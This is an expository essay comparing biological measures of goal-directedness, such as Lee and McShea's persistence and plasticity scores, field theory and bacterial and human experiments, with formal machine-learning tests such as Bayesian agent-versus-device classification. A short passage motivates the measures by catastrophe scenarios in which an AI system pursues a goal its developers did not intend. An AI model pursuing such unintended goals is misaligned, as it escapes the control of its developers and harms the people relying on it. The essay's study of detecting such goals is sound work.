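# Biological measures of persistence and plasticity compared with formal machine-learning measures of goal-directedness

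## What does it mean to measure goal-directedness?

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to reach or keep a particular end state even when circumstances change. Biologists ascribe it to foraging bacteria, migrating birds and the regulation of body temperature. Engineers have built it into thermostats and homing torpedoes, and some researchers now look for it in AI systems. Most people can judge the easy cases by intuition. Measuring goal-directedness means replacing that judgement with a number or a repeatable test. Philosophers of biology have worked on the problem since the 1940s. Machine-learning researchers took it up much later, using tools from probability and causal modelling.

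Suppose a bacterium is swimming in a petri dish with a piece of sugar at the centre. The sugar diffuses outward, so its concentration rises toward the middle of the dish, and the bacterium eventually arrives there. Its arrival is weak evidence of goal-directedness. Lee and McShea (2020) point out in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that in one or two dimensions, even an entity moving at random will eventually reach the goal unless boundaries or repelling forces get in its way. An observer who wants to call the movement goal-directed has to look at what happens under disturbance. If the bacterium heads back toward the sugar after small currents in the fluid knock it off its path, it shows what philosophers call persistence. If it finds the sugar whether it is released at the edge of the dish or near the centre, it shows plasticity, a word that in this literature has nothing to do with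 learning. Since a random swimmer also makes some moves toward the sugar by chance, the observer needs to know how often that would happen before calling the bacterium's movement goal-directed.

Another question is which end state is the goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) retells the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. In a lake, light and oxygen always vary together, so the movement could be keeping either one constant, and watching for longer would not settle which. An experimenter with artificial lamps can vary the light independently of the oxygen, and Wright held that such experiments show that the plankton follow the light. He thought this benefited them by keeping their oxygen supply steady, while Okasha thinks it more likely that it helps them avoid predators.

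Tests like these matter because talk of goals has a poor reputation in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists among the standard complaints that such talk attributes mental action to things without minds and cannot be tested empirically.

### From feedback to internal organisation

The modern attempt to answer those complaints began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of a purposeful system as one that acts to reduce the difference between its present state and a target.

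The 1943 proposal centres on that gap. In negative feedback, the size of the remaining error controls what the system does next, so that signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. A target-seeking torpedo works this way. A clock was made for a purpose and moves in an orderly way, but its motion does not tend toward any final condition. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast to be corrected once it has begun, so Rosenblueth and colleagues counted it as purposeful but not "teleological", a word they reserved for behaviour that feedback corrects along the way. They narrowed the term because their broader definition of purposeful behaviour, as behaviour that one may interpret as directed to a goal, was by their own admission "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". An engineer could check for feedback, and explaining behaviour by feedback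 did not require a cause that comes later than its effect. Feedback does not guarantee success, since a machine that chases a moving light with badly damped feedback will swing wider on each correction and miss.

Two philosophers then shifted attention from the feedback loop to the flexibility of the resulting behaviour. According to Lee and McShea, Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) required a goal-directed system to modify its pattern of behaviour with respect to its target, and Richard Braithwaite (1953) required movement toward the goal under a variety of circumstances. Tugby notes in *Teleology* that Braithwaite's circumstances included both different environmental conditions and different starting places within one environment.

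Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, worked out the account in most detail, first in 1961 and again in the 1970s. In Tugby's reconstruction, the analysis begins with a system S and a state G that S is in or could get into. Several parts of S affect whether G holds, and the state of each part can vary. Nagel called a change in one part a primary variation if it would take S out of G were everything else to stay the same. S is "directively organised" toward G if its parts then change so that S is later back in G or on its way there. The same scheme covers changes in the environment. In a human body, for example, G might be a core temperature of 37 °C. Cold air alone would lower that temperature, but shivering generates enough heat to maintain it. Nagel held that directive organisation comes in degrees, and that a system is more directively organised the more inclusive the range of primary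 variations it can compensate for.

### Behaviour or mechanism

A behavioural account defines goal-directedness by what a system does across different conditions, while a mechanistic account also requires something of the system's internal workings. Lee and McShea classify Sommerhoff's and Braithwaite's accounts as behavioural, and Nagel's account and the 1943 essay's as mechanistic.

Definitions of goal-directedness do not divide neatly into those based on behaviour and those based on internal mechanism. Rosenblueth and colleagues called their method "behavioristic" and said that it leaves out the object's internal structure. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) accordingly groups them with Braithwaite, and groups Sommerhoff with Nagel as someone who added further constraints. Nagel is also hard to place. He explained goal-directedness by the way a system's parts respond to one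 another, but his formal definition does not say what mechanism produces the response, and Okasha reads him as looking for a purely behavioural definition. Feedback and compensation are hard to assign to either category because they concern how behaviour comes about, yet an observer can often detect them from outside by disturbing the system and watching.

The distinction still matters because two systems can behave alike for very different reasons. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, but most of these philosophers did not want to call it goal-directed, and Nagel added a condition partly to exclude such cases. Purely behavioural definitions are the most prone to overbreadth, which means counting systems without goals as goal-directed.

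The biologist Ernst Mayr tied goal-directedness more closely to internal causes than Nagel did. For Mayr, a process is goal-directed when an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, guides it. Nagel replied that nobody observes the program when judging that a salmon is heading for its natal stream, so the judgement must rest on something else. Okasha rejects Mayr's genetic program as a poor description of how genes work, but he also finds Nagel's reply weak. He seems right about the reply, because how people recognise a property is a separate matter from what the property consists in. So someone who thinks that goal-directedness is an internal property can still accept a behavioural score as evidence of it, as a doctor accepts a thermometer reading as evidence of infection. Lee and McShea claim even less for their scores, since they apply them to systems that people already agree are goal-directed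 and set no value above which a system qualifies.

There is dispute over whether goal-directedness is a single property that can be measured. Okasha observes that the standard examples of goal-directed processes include a tadpole's development, foraging, writing an article and the operation of an engine, and that understanding how one of these works teaches us nothing about how the others work. He suggests that all they have in common may be that they seem purposeful to human observers. He thinks the best hope for an objective property is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about, but he leaves open whether all the usual examples have such a state.

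### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to keep using goals without first settling that dispute. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. To predict a chess computer's moves, one could calculate the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), reason from how its programmers designed it to work (the design stance), or assume that it has the goal of winning and some information about the board, and that it will choose sensible moves given both (the intentional stance). Only the intentional stance is practical for a human opponent, who can seldom use it to predict the exact next move but can rule out obvious blunders and get a good idea of who will win.

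Dennett held that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it makes predictions more accurate or makes prediction feasible at all. He was willing to ascribe goals to thermostats. As Okasha reports the position, we should ask only whether it helps to treat behaviour as though it stemmed from beliefs and desires, and it is a mistake to ask whether it really does. Okasha allows that there may be no sharp line between real and as-if goals, but he says that some attributions are plainly anthropomorphic.

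Dennett's criterion doesn't specify the baseline against which assuming a goal must improve prediction, so a measure has to supply one. Among the formal measures, Bayesian classification compares the assumption of a goal with that of a "device", a plain rule that turns inputs into outputs, and maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) compares it with random action. Causal discovery of agents instead looks at whether a system's behaviour would change if its actions came to have different consequences.

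AI researchers have a practical reason to want such measures. In many scenarios where advanced AI causes a catastrophe, a system pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. Developers therefore need some way to tell whether a trained system is pursuing a goal and, if so, which one.

### The formal vocabulary

The formal measures share a few basic terms, and one neighbour with an umbrella is enough to explain them.

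A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It doesn't include the reasons for those actions. For example, the neighbour's policy might be to take her umbrella on 90% of mornings when the forecast is for rain and on 10% of mornings when it is for dry weather.

A *utility function* represents a candidate goal by assigning a number to each outcome. Staying dry with nothing to carry might score 10, staying dry with an umbrella 7, and getting soaked 0. An observer proposes these numbers as a hypothesis about the neighbour's preferences, though she need not have any such numbers in her head, and works out what someone with those preferences would do.

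*Likelihood* is the probability of the observations if a given hypothesis is true. Rain is forecast on two of five mornings, and the neighbour takes the umbrella only on those two. If she wants to stay dry without carrying things needlessly, and makes the right choice nine times in ten, the likelihood of this record is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If she decides by tossing a fair coin each morning, it is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The record is therefore about 19 times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under the coin hypothesis. The probability that she has the goal also depends on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

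*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a choice is, here in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. If a neighbour decides whether to take an umbrella each morning by tossing a fair coin, the choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the highest possible with two options. Under the 90% policy, the entropy is about 0.33 nats once the forecast is known, and if the neighbour always takes the umbrella, it is zero. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't indicate a goal, because rigid habit also produces it.

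A *causal graph* is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Here, arrows run from the weather to the forecast, from the forecast to the umbrella, and from the weather to the wet pavement. Umbrellas and wet pavements appear on the same days, but no arrow joins them because neither causes the other.

An *intervention* sets one variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes, and lets the rest of the graph respond. If someone hands out umbrellas on a dry morning, the pavement stays dry. If someone gives the neighbour a false forecast of rain, she probably takes her umbrella. Cutting holes in the umbrella and letting her find out is more revealing. If she then leaves it at home on rainy days, she had been carrying it because it kept her dry, but if she still carries it, habit looks like the better explanation. Wright's artificial lamps are also an intervention, because they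 set the light without directly changing the oxygen.

### How much disturbance counts

Measured goal-directedness depends on what the tester changes and by how much. A perturbation, in a sense broad enough for both biology and machine learning, is any displacement, obstacle, new starting point or change in the surroundings that could keep a system from an end state. A measure's perturbation range is the set of perturbations under which the system must succeed, or over which its success is averaged, along with the weight given to each.

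The weights given to the test conditions can matter as much as which conditions are included. Suppose a bacterium reaches the sugar within ten minutes on 95% of trials from one centimetre away and on 20% of trials from four centimetres. An experimenter who weights the two distances equally reports a success rate of 57.5%, while one who runs nine near trials for every far one can expect 87.5% for the same bacterium.

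The biological accounts include a range of disturbances but do not specify it. Tugby defines persistence as compensation for disturbances "within a certain range", and says that any specific number of disturbances a system must withstand would be somewhat arbitrary. Yet the choice of range can change whether a system counts as goal-directed. Okasha describes the *Portia* spider, which appears to scan the terrain before it sets off, then reaches its prey by long detours that take the prey out of its sight. Experiments showed that the spider follows a rule of thumb, turning according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, although the scanning and the detours look like planning. Okasha warns more generally that much behaviour is plastic only within narrow bounds, and that a clever experimenter can often make an apparently intelligent animal look rather stupid.

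Formal measures have the same dependence, though the mathematics can make it harder to see. In a town where it never rains, the neighbour goes out without an umbrella every day, and she would do so whether she cared about staying dry or didn't own an umbrella. No calculation on that record can distinguish the two explanations. To distinguish them, an observer has to add rainy mornings, real or hypothetical, and decide how much weight to give them.

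For each measure, biological or formal, we need to ask what range of perturbations it assumes, who chose that range, and which known counterexamples it excludes, such as a ball in a bowl or a rock that happens to block a pipe. A high score is little evidence of goal-directedness if objects like these can also get one.

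## How are persistence and plasticity measured in living things?

Nagel thought that directive organisation comes in degrees, but he gave no procedure for measuring it. Lee and McShea developed a procedure for things that move. Their data are tracks, which are records of an animal's or cell's position at successive moments. From a set of tracks and a known goal, they compute two numbers, P for persistence and Q for plasticity. They tried these measures on swimming bacteria and on a person feeling for a hidden source of heat.

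### Persistence as an excess over chance

The simplest measure of persistence would be the share of moves that bring the entity closer to its goal. If it makes N moves and G of them are "good" in this sense, the share is G/N. But something wandering at random along a line makes good moves half the time, so a raw share of 0.5 would mean nothing. Lee and McShea therefore subtract the chance rate R, the probability that a randomly moving entity would make a good move from the same place:

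P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

The numerator is the excess over chance and the denominator is the largest excess possible. P is 1 for an entity that always moves closer and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On an open line, R is 0.5, so the formula reduces to 2G/N − 1.

If an entity steers toward the goal on a fraction P of its moves and moves at random on the rest, its share of good moves is P + (1 − P)R. Solving for P gives the formula above. A bacterium that steered on one move in 25 and moved at random on the other 24 would therefore have a P of 0.04.

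R varies from place to place, as a 6 × 6 grid shows. An entity on the grid can move only along the lines, one point at a time. The last column gives the formula's result for an imaginary entity that makes good moves 70% of the time.

| Place on the grid | Available moves | Good moves | R | P at 70% good moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: in line with the goal, away from the edges | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
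| C: on an edge | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| D: diagonal to the goal, away from the edges | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| B: in a corner | 2 | 2 | 1 | undefined |

The same record of success gives a higher P at A than at D because good moves are harder to make by accident at A. In the corner, every available move brings the entity closer, so a goal-seeker and a random wanderer would behave alike, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

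When an analyst pools moves from several places, R has to be an average weighted by the number of moves the entity made at each place. For example, A and C are both two steps from the goal. With one move at each, R for that distance is 0.29. With four more moves at C, it rises to about 0.32.

Edges are one example of what Lee and McShea call teleologically relevant conditions, which are any factors that make an entity's movement depart from randomness. Bacteria near the rim of a petri dish tend to move toward the centre whether or not there is food there, because the rim blocks the other directions. The analyst can correct for this through R, or compute P separately for the rim and the interior. Which influences need correcting depends on the question. If a bacterium seeks both food and light, for example, someone studying its search for food needs to correct for the effect of light.

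Sometimes the space needs dividing because the entity's senses have a limited range. Suppose a blindfolded person is trying to find a pizza in a large field and can't smell it from more than ten metres away. Beyond ten metres his persistence is zero, and combining his moves there with those he makes closer in would give a number that doesn't describe his behaviour in either area.

The formula has no term for a perturbation, although persistence is supposed to be recovery from one. Lee and McShea reason that any perturbation leaves the entity at some new location, and that what matters is whether it then tends to move toward the goal. So they measure that tendency from wherever the entity happens to be, and they didn't push the subject off course in either of their experiments. This is convenient, but it assumes that a perturbation changes only the entity's position. The assumption would hold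 for a current that carried a bacterium sideways, but not for a chemical that dulled its receptors.

Ecologists who study random walks use "persistence" to mean the tendency to keep moving in the same direction. A bacterium swimming steadily away from food is highly persistent in this sense but has a negative P. Lee and McShea treat a negative P as randomness because they assume that the goal attracts the entity.

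### Plasticity as the cost of distance

For plasticity, the analyst takes tracks that reached the goal, groups them by starting distance and finds the median path length in each group. The next step is to plot those medians against starting distance and fit a straight line through the origin. If S is the slope of that line, then

Q = 1 / S

An entity that always goes straight to its goal travels only its starting distance, so S is 1 and Q is 1. If the median path is 20 centimetres from a starting distance of 10 centimetres, and 40 centimetres from a starting distance of 20, S is 2 and Q is 0.5. Medians work well here because a path can't be shorter than the direct distance but can be any amount longer, and a few very long paths would raise an average.

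P compares the entity's movement with random movement, while Q compares it with a perfect path. Lee and McShea chose a different baseline for Q because the number of steps a random walker takes to reach the goal varies so widely between trials that path length has no stable relationship to starting distance. On an unbounded line, the average number of steps is infinite. A perfect path always has the same length, so it can serve as a standard.

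The drawback of Q is that it has no correction for chance. P measures how far an entity is from random movement, but a Q of 0.2 doesn't show what an entity moving at random would have scored in the same space. Q is also not corrected for the shape of the space, as Lee and McShea acknowledge.

Q measures something narrower than what Nagel and Sommerhoff meant by plasticity. They asked whether a system can reach its goal from a variety of starting points, whereas Q measures how much extra distance the system travels for each unit of starting distance. Runs that never reach the goal have no path length, so Q leaves them out. A bird that flew straight home from the north but never got home from the south could therefore have a Q of 1. Biologists have long used similar ratios for movement, such as the "straightness index", which divides the net distance covered by the length of the path. Connecting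 such ratios with the philosophical debate about goals was new.

### Bacteria in a chemical gradient

Remy Colin and Victor Sourjik of the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology supplied recordings of *E. coli* swimming in a narrow channel. The concentration of MeAsp, a chemical that attracts the bacteria although they can't metabolise it, rose steadily from zero at one end of the channel to a high level at the other. *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a while (a run), then reorients at random (a tumble). It moves towards higher concentrations because its runs last longer when the concentration is increasing.

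Lee and McShea used only movement along the gradient, measuring position on a scale from 0 at the highest concentration to 1,022 at the lowest. They discarded tracks shorter than two seconds, recorded each bacterium's position every half second, and counted a half-second move as good if it ended at a higher concentration. They divided the scale into ten bands of 100 units and a last one of 22, and computed P for each. No walls blocked movement along the gradient, so R was 0.5 throughout.

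The bias was slight. Between 500 and 600, for example, 13,748 of the bacteria's 26,303 moves were good, or 52.3%, which gives a P of 0.045. P ranged from 0.029 to 0.052 across the nine bands between 100 and 1,000. If the moves were independent, chance would seldom put P more than about 0.012 from zero with about 26,000 moves. Successive half-seconds of one bacterium's swimming aren't independent, so the true margin is wider, but chance is a poor explanation because all nine bands agree.

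The two end bands look different, with P slightly below zero at the high-concentration end and 0.157 at the low-concentration end. Lee and McShea think both figures are probably artefacts, because bacteria that swim out of the recorded area tend to leave tracks too short to pass the two-second filter.

Computing Q requires a finishing line, and the channel had none, so the researchers set one at 300. They used tracks that started up to 100 units away on the low-concentration side and reached the line. The slope was 1.401, which gives a Q of 0.714. With the line at 100, the slope was 1.994 and Q fell to 0.502. The researchers take this difference as a sign that plasticity varies with concentration, though they chose where to put the line.

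### A finger on a warm plate

For the second demonstration, Lee and McShea drew a 17 × 9 grid on a metal plate, with points about 2.5 centimetres apart, and placed a heat source underneath. Once the temperature had settled, a volunteer who didn't know where the heat was put one finger on the centre of the grid and moved it along the lines until he found the source. They repeated this 40 times with the source in different places, and each time recorded where he first felt warmth.

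Grouping the moves by distance from the source gives an average R for each distance. Between one and two units away, the volunteer made 136 moves, of which 89 were good. R was 0.379, so P was 0.44. Between eight and nine units away, half of his 38 moves were good, R was 0.452 and P was 0.09. At distances up to about 12 units, P ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Further out, there were too few moves to give a usable P. It was −0.24 in one band with ten moves and 1.0 in another with two.

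On average, the volunteer first felt warmth 3.92 units from the source, and P was clearly higher within that radius than beyond it. P also averaged well above zero beyond the radius, where it should have been zero because he had nothing to guide him. Lee and McShea explain that he could see the edges of the plate and preferred to explore new ground, so he turned back toward the middle more often than a random mover would. Turning back from an edge tends to bring the finger closer to a source that could be almost anywhere on the plate.

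The explanation is convincing, and it reveals a weakness in P. R represents a wanderer who is equally likely to make any available move. A sensible searcher with no information about the goal's location can do better than that wanderer and so get a positive P. In principle the analyst could raise R to account for the searcher's habits, but would need to know them first.

The slope for plasticity was 5.673, so each extra unit of starting distance added nearly six steps to the typical search. This gives a Q of 0.176, although the paper's discussion reports 0.181, which doesn't match the slope. Even a volunteer who knew where the heat was couldn't always have scored 1, because starting distance was measured in a straight line while the finger had to follow the grid. For a source three units across and three up, the straight-line distance is 4.24 units, but the shortest permitted route is six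 steps. The grid explains only a small part of the gap between 0.176 and 1, and most of the extra length must come from searching before the volunteer felt any warmth.

### One property or two?

Lee and McShea conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, so goal-directedness is a composite, as some psychologists believe intelligence is. They argue for this partly through a thought experiment about two people with the same goal. One works at it constantly but inefficiently, in fine zigzags. His P is high because nearly all his moves bring him slightly closer, but his Q is low because his path is very long. The other mostly makes small, aimless movements and occasionally strides straight toward the goal. Few of her moves are good, but she wastes little distance, so she has a low P and a high Q.

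In the example, the two formulas give different results because the moves differ in how much progress they make. P counts a small advance and a large one as one good move each, whereas Q depends on distance.

When all moves are the same size, P and Q largely lose their independence. If an entity moves along a line one unit at a time with a constant bias, its average progress per move is the share of good moves minus the share of bad ones, which is 2G/N − 1, or P. It needs d/P moves on average to cover a distance d, so the slope of average path length against distance is 1/P. In this case, the simplest the paper considers, Q therefore equals P if we use averages instead of medians.

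The other argument is based on the demonstrations, in which the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity and the human had the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with Lee and McShea's statement in the same paper that they make little of the differences between the two species. They explain that the values come from very different setups and that a meaningful comparison would need similar ones. Without a common scale, it's unclear what makes 0.04 or 0.176 "low".

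The paper gives the move counts for the human data, so the data can be checked against the equal-step case. Over all 40 runs the volunteer made 917 moves, 566 toward the source and 351 away, for a net progress of 215 moves, or 0.23 per move. If every move had changed the distance by one full unit, Q would be about 0.23. The reported value is 0.176, and some shortfall is expected because a step along the grid often brings the finger less than a full unit closer. P for all the moves together, with R weighted in the same way, is 0.31. The two measures are therefore fairly close for the human, and the impression of high P with low Q comes largely from comparing persistence near the source with path length over the whole search.

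With a constant P of 0.04 and equal steps, the bacteria's average path should be 25 times the starting distance, and their median path from ten steps away should be more than ten times that distance. Lee and McShea report slopes of only 1.4 and 2.0. Unequal steps are unlikely to explain this gap, because each move was half a second of swimming, so a longer run toward the attractant counts as more good moves rather than one bigger move.

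A more likely cause is the selection of tracks. In the human experiment, every run continued until the finger reached the heat. In the bacterial experiment, only the small subset of tracks that crossed the goal line during the recording counted toward Q. Lee and McShea acknowledge this but see no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope, since medians resist outliers. I would expect a bias, because even a bacterium indifferent to MeAsp would seem to travel efficiently if the analyst kept only the tracks that happened to cross the line in time. Using the median can't correct for the large group of long paths that the recording cut off.

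A stronger test would follow every bacterium until it arrived, or vary one condition within a single setup and check whether P and Q changed separately. The thought experiment shows that P and Q can differ, but the demonstrations add little support.

### Field theory

Neither formula explains what makes something persistent or plastic. McShea had already proposed an explanation, which he and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock call field theory. He first stated it in *Upper-directed systems* (McShea, 2012): all seemingly goal-directed systems consist of an entity moving within a larger structure, or field, that directs it toward the goal. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the target ship, and for a bacterium, it is the chemical gradient. Because the field extends over a wide area, it is still present when the entity strays, which makes persistence possible, and it is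 present at many starting points, which makes plasticity possible. This explanation does not require future events to cause present behavior.

A field in this sense must be physical, larger than the entity, able to affect it across a region rather than at one point, and stable for long enough to guide its movement. The wall of a balloon qualifies, since moving the balloon shifts the average position of the gas inside. One billiard ball striking another doesn't, because the two are of similar size and the effect is local.

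The best evidence for the theory comes from removing or altering the field. Young sunflowers follow the sun from east to west, but *An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea, 2021) reports that they stop doing so in greenhouses with a fixed light source, even though they appear to have an internal daily clock that might have driven the movement. Dung beetles roll their dung away from the pile in straight lines, which keeps them from circling back to rivals that might steal it. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes experiments in which beetles became disoriented when researchers fitted them with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept a straight course.

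A field can also lie inside an organism, as long as it is outside the part it directs. After researchers cut the head and tail off a flatworm and altered the electrical state of the remaining piece, the worm could regrow with a head at each end. It regrew two heads again after later cuts, although its genes had not changed. Babcock and McShea take this as evidence that an electrical field across the body guides the cells.

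These cases show that information about direction often comes from outside the entity, but not that the goal does. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, notes that a neon sign outside a restaurant draws people to the restaurant and moths to the sign, while a coyote keeps away from both. The light is the same for all three, so the difference in where they go must come from the animals. Similarly, sea turtles find their way by the Earth's magnetic field, but each returns to its own birthplace because it learned the magnetic conditions there when young. McShea accepts that internal mechanisms are essential but reserves the word "direct" for the field. He also says that he and the feedback theorists agree about how a torpedo works, so part of the dispute is over which component to emphasize.

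McShea presents field theory as an empirical claim about how goal-directed systems work, not as a definition of goal-directedness, and he allows that exceptions are possible in principle. For example, a self-driving car could follow a fixed list of turns with no outside guidance, but the first small error would ruin the journey. The theory counts even a ball in a bowl as minimally goal-directed, which McShea accepts because he thinks goal-directedness comes in degrees. He also applies the theory to evolution. The white-throated rail, a bird, colonised the island of Aldabra twice and evolved flightlessness there each time, which he attributes to an "ecological field" that probably included an absence of predators. The theory also extends to human wants, which would act as fields on thoughts and behaviour, though McShea calls this application speculative in *Recent Research*.

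P and Q don't depend on field theory, so someone who rejects it can still count good moves and measure paths. But the theory does suggest where to look for changes in P. Persistence should drop where the field becomes too weak to detect, as it did when the volunteer was too far away to feel warmth.

### Where the measures apply

The measures work only when the goal is outside the entity, attractive and reasonably stable, and the analyst knows where it is. Lee and McShea say that P and Q don't work for a rabbit fleeing a fox, because the rabbit has no destination to approach. The dung beetle's escape from the pile has the same problem, so field theory covers cases that the measures don't. Goals that a person pursues only in thought are also hard to measure, because there is no track to record.

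The entity also has to be stable. If a bacterium's sensitivity changes during a recording, or if some bacteria in the sample respond much more strongly than others, a single P describes none of them well. The calculations treat each track as independent, so they miss any influence the bacteria have on one another. The runs also have to start from different distances, because otherwise there would be no slope to fit.

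Persistence and plasticity can also be measured without movement through physical space. For example, an analyst could count the intervals in which the temperature of a house with a thermostat gets closer to the set point. Lee and McShea also suggest comparing successive generations of floor-sweeping robots. In every case, the values describe an entity in a particular setting. Lee and McShea compare goal-directedness to biological fitness, which likewise depends on both the organism and its environment.

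Lee and McShea set no score that qualifies something as goal-directed, but they leave open the possibility that someone might eventually find a threshold on P, or a critical combination of P and Q. Without one, researchers can't use the measures to settle a dispute about whether something has a goal at all.

No study published since 2020 appears to apply P or Q to new data. McShea and Babcock have concentrated on the theory. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) uses that theory to argue against either/or divisions, such as the one between systems that can intend or seek and systems that can't. In *Agency as internal control* (2024), Babcock and McShea separate goal-directedness from agency, which they think also requires the right kind of hierarchical organisation inside the entity. McShea wrote in 2023 that the measures "are not the end of the story"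 and suggested that a complete measure might include the complexity of the field and how precisely the entity can follow its target path.

A related measure, from Chis-Ciure and Levin's *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (2025), compares a biological agent's cost of reaching a goal with that of a random walk. It is the base-ten logarithm of the random walk's cost divided by the agent's. An agent that matches the random walk scores 0, and one that reaches the goal at a hundredth of the cost scores 2. Q has no such zero point. But the comparison requires the random walk's average cost to be finite, which it isn't on an unbounded line.

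## How does Bayesian classification tell an agent from a device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses probability theory to address whether a moving thing has a goal at all, which P and Q can't be used to determine. The paper turns two of Dennett's stances into competing ways of predicting a system. One describes the system as a *device*, by its input-output rule alone, and the other describes it as an *agent* pursuing a utility function. An observer calculates how well each description would have predicted what the system did, then uses Bayes' rule to convert the comparison into a probability that the system is an agent.

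### From a history to a probability

At each time step the system receives an input, such as the sight of a wall ahead, and produces an output, such as a move. The inputs and outputs so far make up its history. A device is a rule that uses the history to assign a probability to each possible next output. An agent's policy is a rule of the same kind, so one system can fit both descriptions. The descriptions differ in how the observer arrives at the rule. For an agent, the observer names a utility function and an environment, then works out which actions would yield the most utility there in the long run.

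The observer doesn't know which device or which goal is the right one, so Orseau and colleagues average over many of them. They call the average a mixture. For devices it is

M_d = sum over devices d of w_d × (probability that d produces these outputs, given these inputs)

where w_d is the weight the observer gives device d beforehand, and all the weights add up to 1. M_g is the corresponding sum over goals. Each class as a whole starts with a probability of 1/2, so the halves cancel and Bayes' rule gives

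P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

If the history is nine times as probable under the goals as under the devices, the probability of "agent" is 0.9. The probabilities of "agent" and "device" always add up to 1, so the test can't return "neither".

### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

In the most general version of the test, the weight of a device or a goal halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. The result then depends on whether the device description or the goal description is shorter, after adding a penalty for any behaviour the description fails to predict. The paper illustrates this with three examples from Dennett.

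An explanation in terms of a goal has to predict how a system gets somewhere as well as where it ends up. A thrown stone, for example, follows a parabola to the ground, and Newton's laws give the whole path. A goal of reaching the ground wouldn't explain the parabola without further assumptions, because many other paths also end there.

A thermostat is a borderline case because it can be described as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The two descriptions are about equally long and predict nearly the same switching on and off, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent should stay near 1/2. Watching it for longer would not change that, because evidence only helps when the two descriptions predict different behavior.

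The last example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. The network can choose a strong move directly from the board without searching ahead, so its mechanism is as reactive as the thermostat's. But describing that mechanism would take mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A system can therefore count as an agent in this test without planning.

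The goal in the Go example is a short description only if we don't count the rules of Go or the computation needed to work out good moves from them. Orseau and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which everything may look like an agent if the weights penalise devices for the computing time they need but don't penalise agents for planning. They suggest counting the length of each utility function twice to compensate. That may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, and a different correction could change how a borderline case is classified. The example also has to stay informal, because nobody can compute perfect play in Go and so nobody can count the network's mistakes.

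### Calculating the two likelihoods

For their experiments, the researchers replaced these general mixtures with small ones that a computer could handle. They built a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. The experimenter chooses the triangle's path, and the test classifies it. The candidate goals are reaching the red, green, blue or magenta balloon, each with a weight of 1/4.

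A perfectly rational agent would never make a bad move, so one mistake would rule out a goal completely. To avoid this, the model gives agents an error rate, ε. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes one of the best actions for its goal, and with probability ε it takes one of the others. The observer doesn't know ε and averages over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. For a goal u, the average has a closed form:

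L(u) = (product over good moves of 1/k) × (product over bad moves of 1/(A − k)) × 1 / [(N + 1) × C(N, G)]

Here A is the number of possible actions, k is the number tied for best at that step, N is the number of moves, G is the number of good moves, and C(N, G) is the number of ways to pick G moves out of N. Suppose there are four actions and only one is best at each step. Ten good moves out of ten have a likelihood of 1/11, and a particular record with eight good moves out of ten has a likelihood of 1/4,455. A random mover would produce either record with a probability of about one in a million, so a system that errs a fifth of the time still looks strongly goal-directed.

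The devices have much less information to work with. Each one reacts only to its context, which consists of the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and its own last action. That makes 24 contexts, and about 280 trillion ways to assign one action to each. Orseau and colleagues also allow devices to be unreliable, and average over every possible set of action probabilities in each context:

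M_d = product over contexts of (A − 1)! × (product over actions i of n_i!) / (n + A − 1)!

where n is the number of visits to the context and n_i is the number of times the system took action i there. The formula is equivalent to predicting each move from the moves made earlier in the same context. With four actions, the first has a predicted probability of 1/4. If the system repeats that action at every visit, the predictions rise to 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7. A system that reacts in a regular way soon becomes easy to predict as a device.

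### What the test concluded

The paper reports each likelihood as a negative natural logarithm, in nats. A lower figure means a better prediction, and a gap of 2.3 nats means odds of ten to one. The last column below converts the gaps into probabilities.

| Path of the triangle | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 4 in a billion |
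| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | below 1 in 10 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 99.999% |
| Changes its target on the way, then heads for the green balloon | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost 100% |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

The paper reports a gap of 17.24 nats for the wall-following path, but the likelihoods it gives differ by 25.46 nats. The conclusion is the same with either number.

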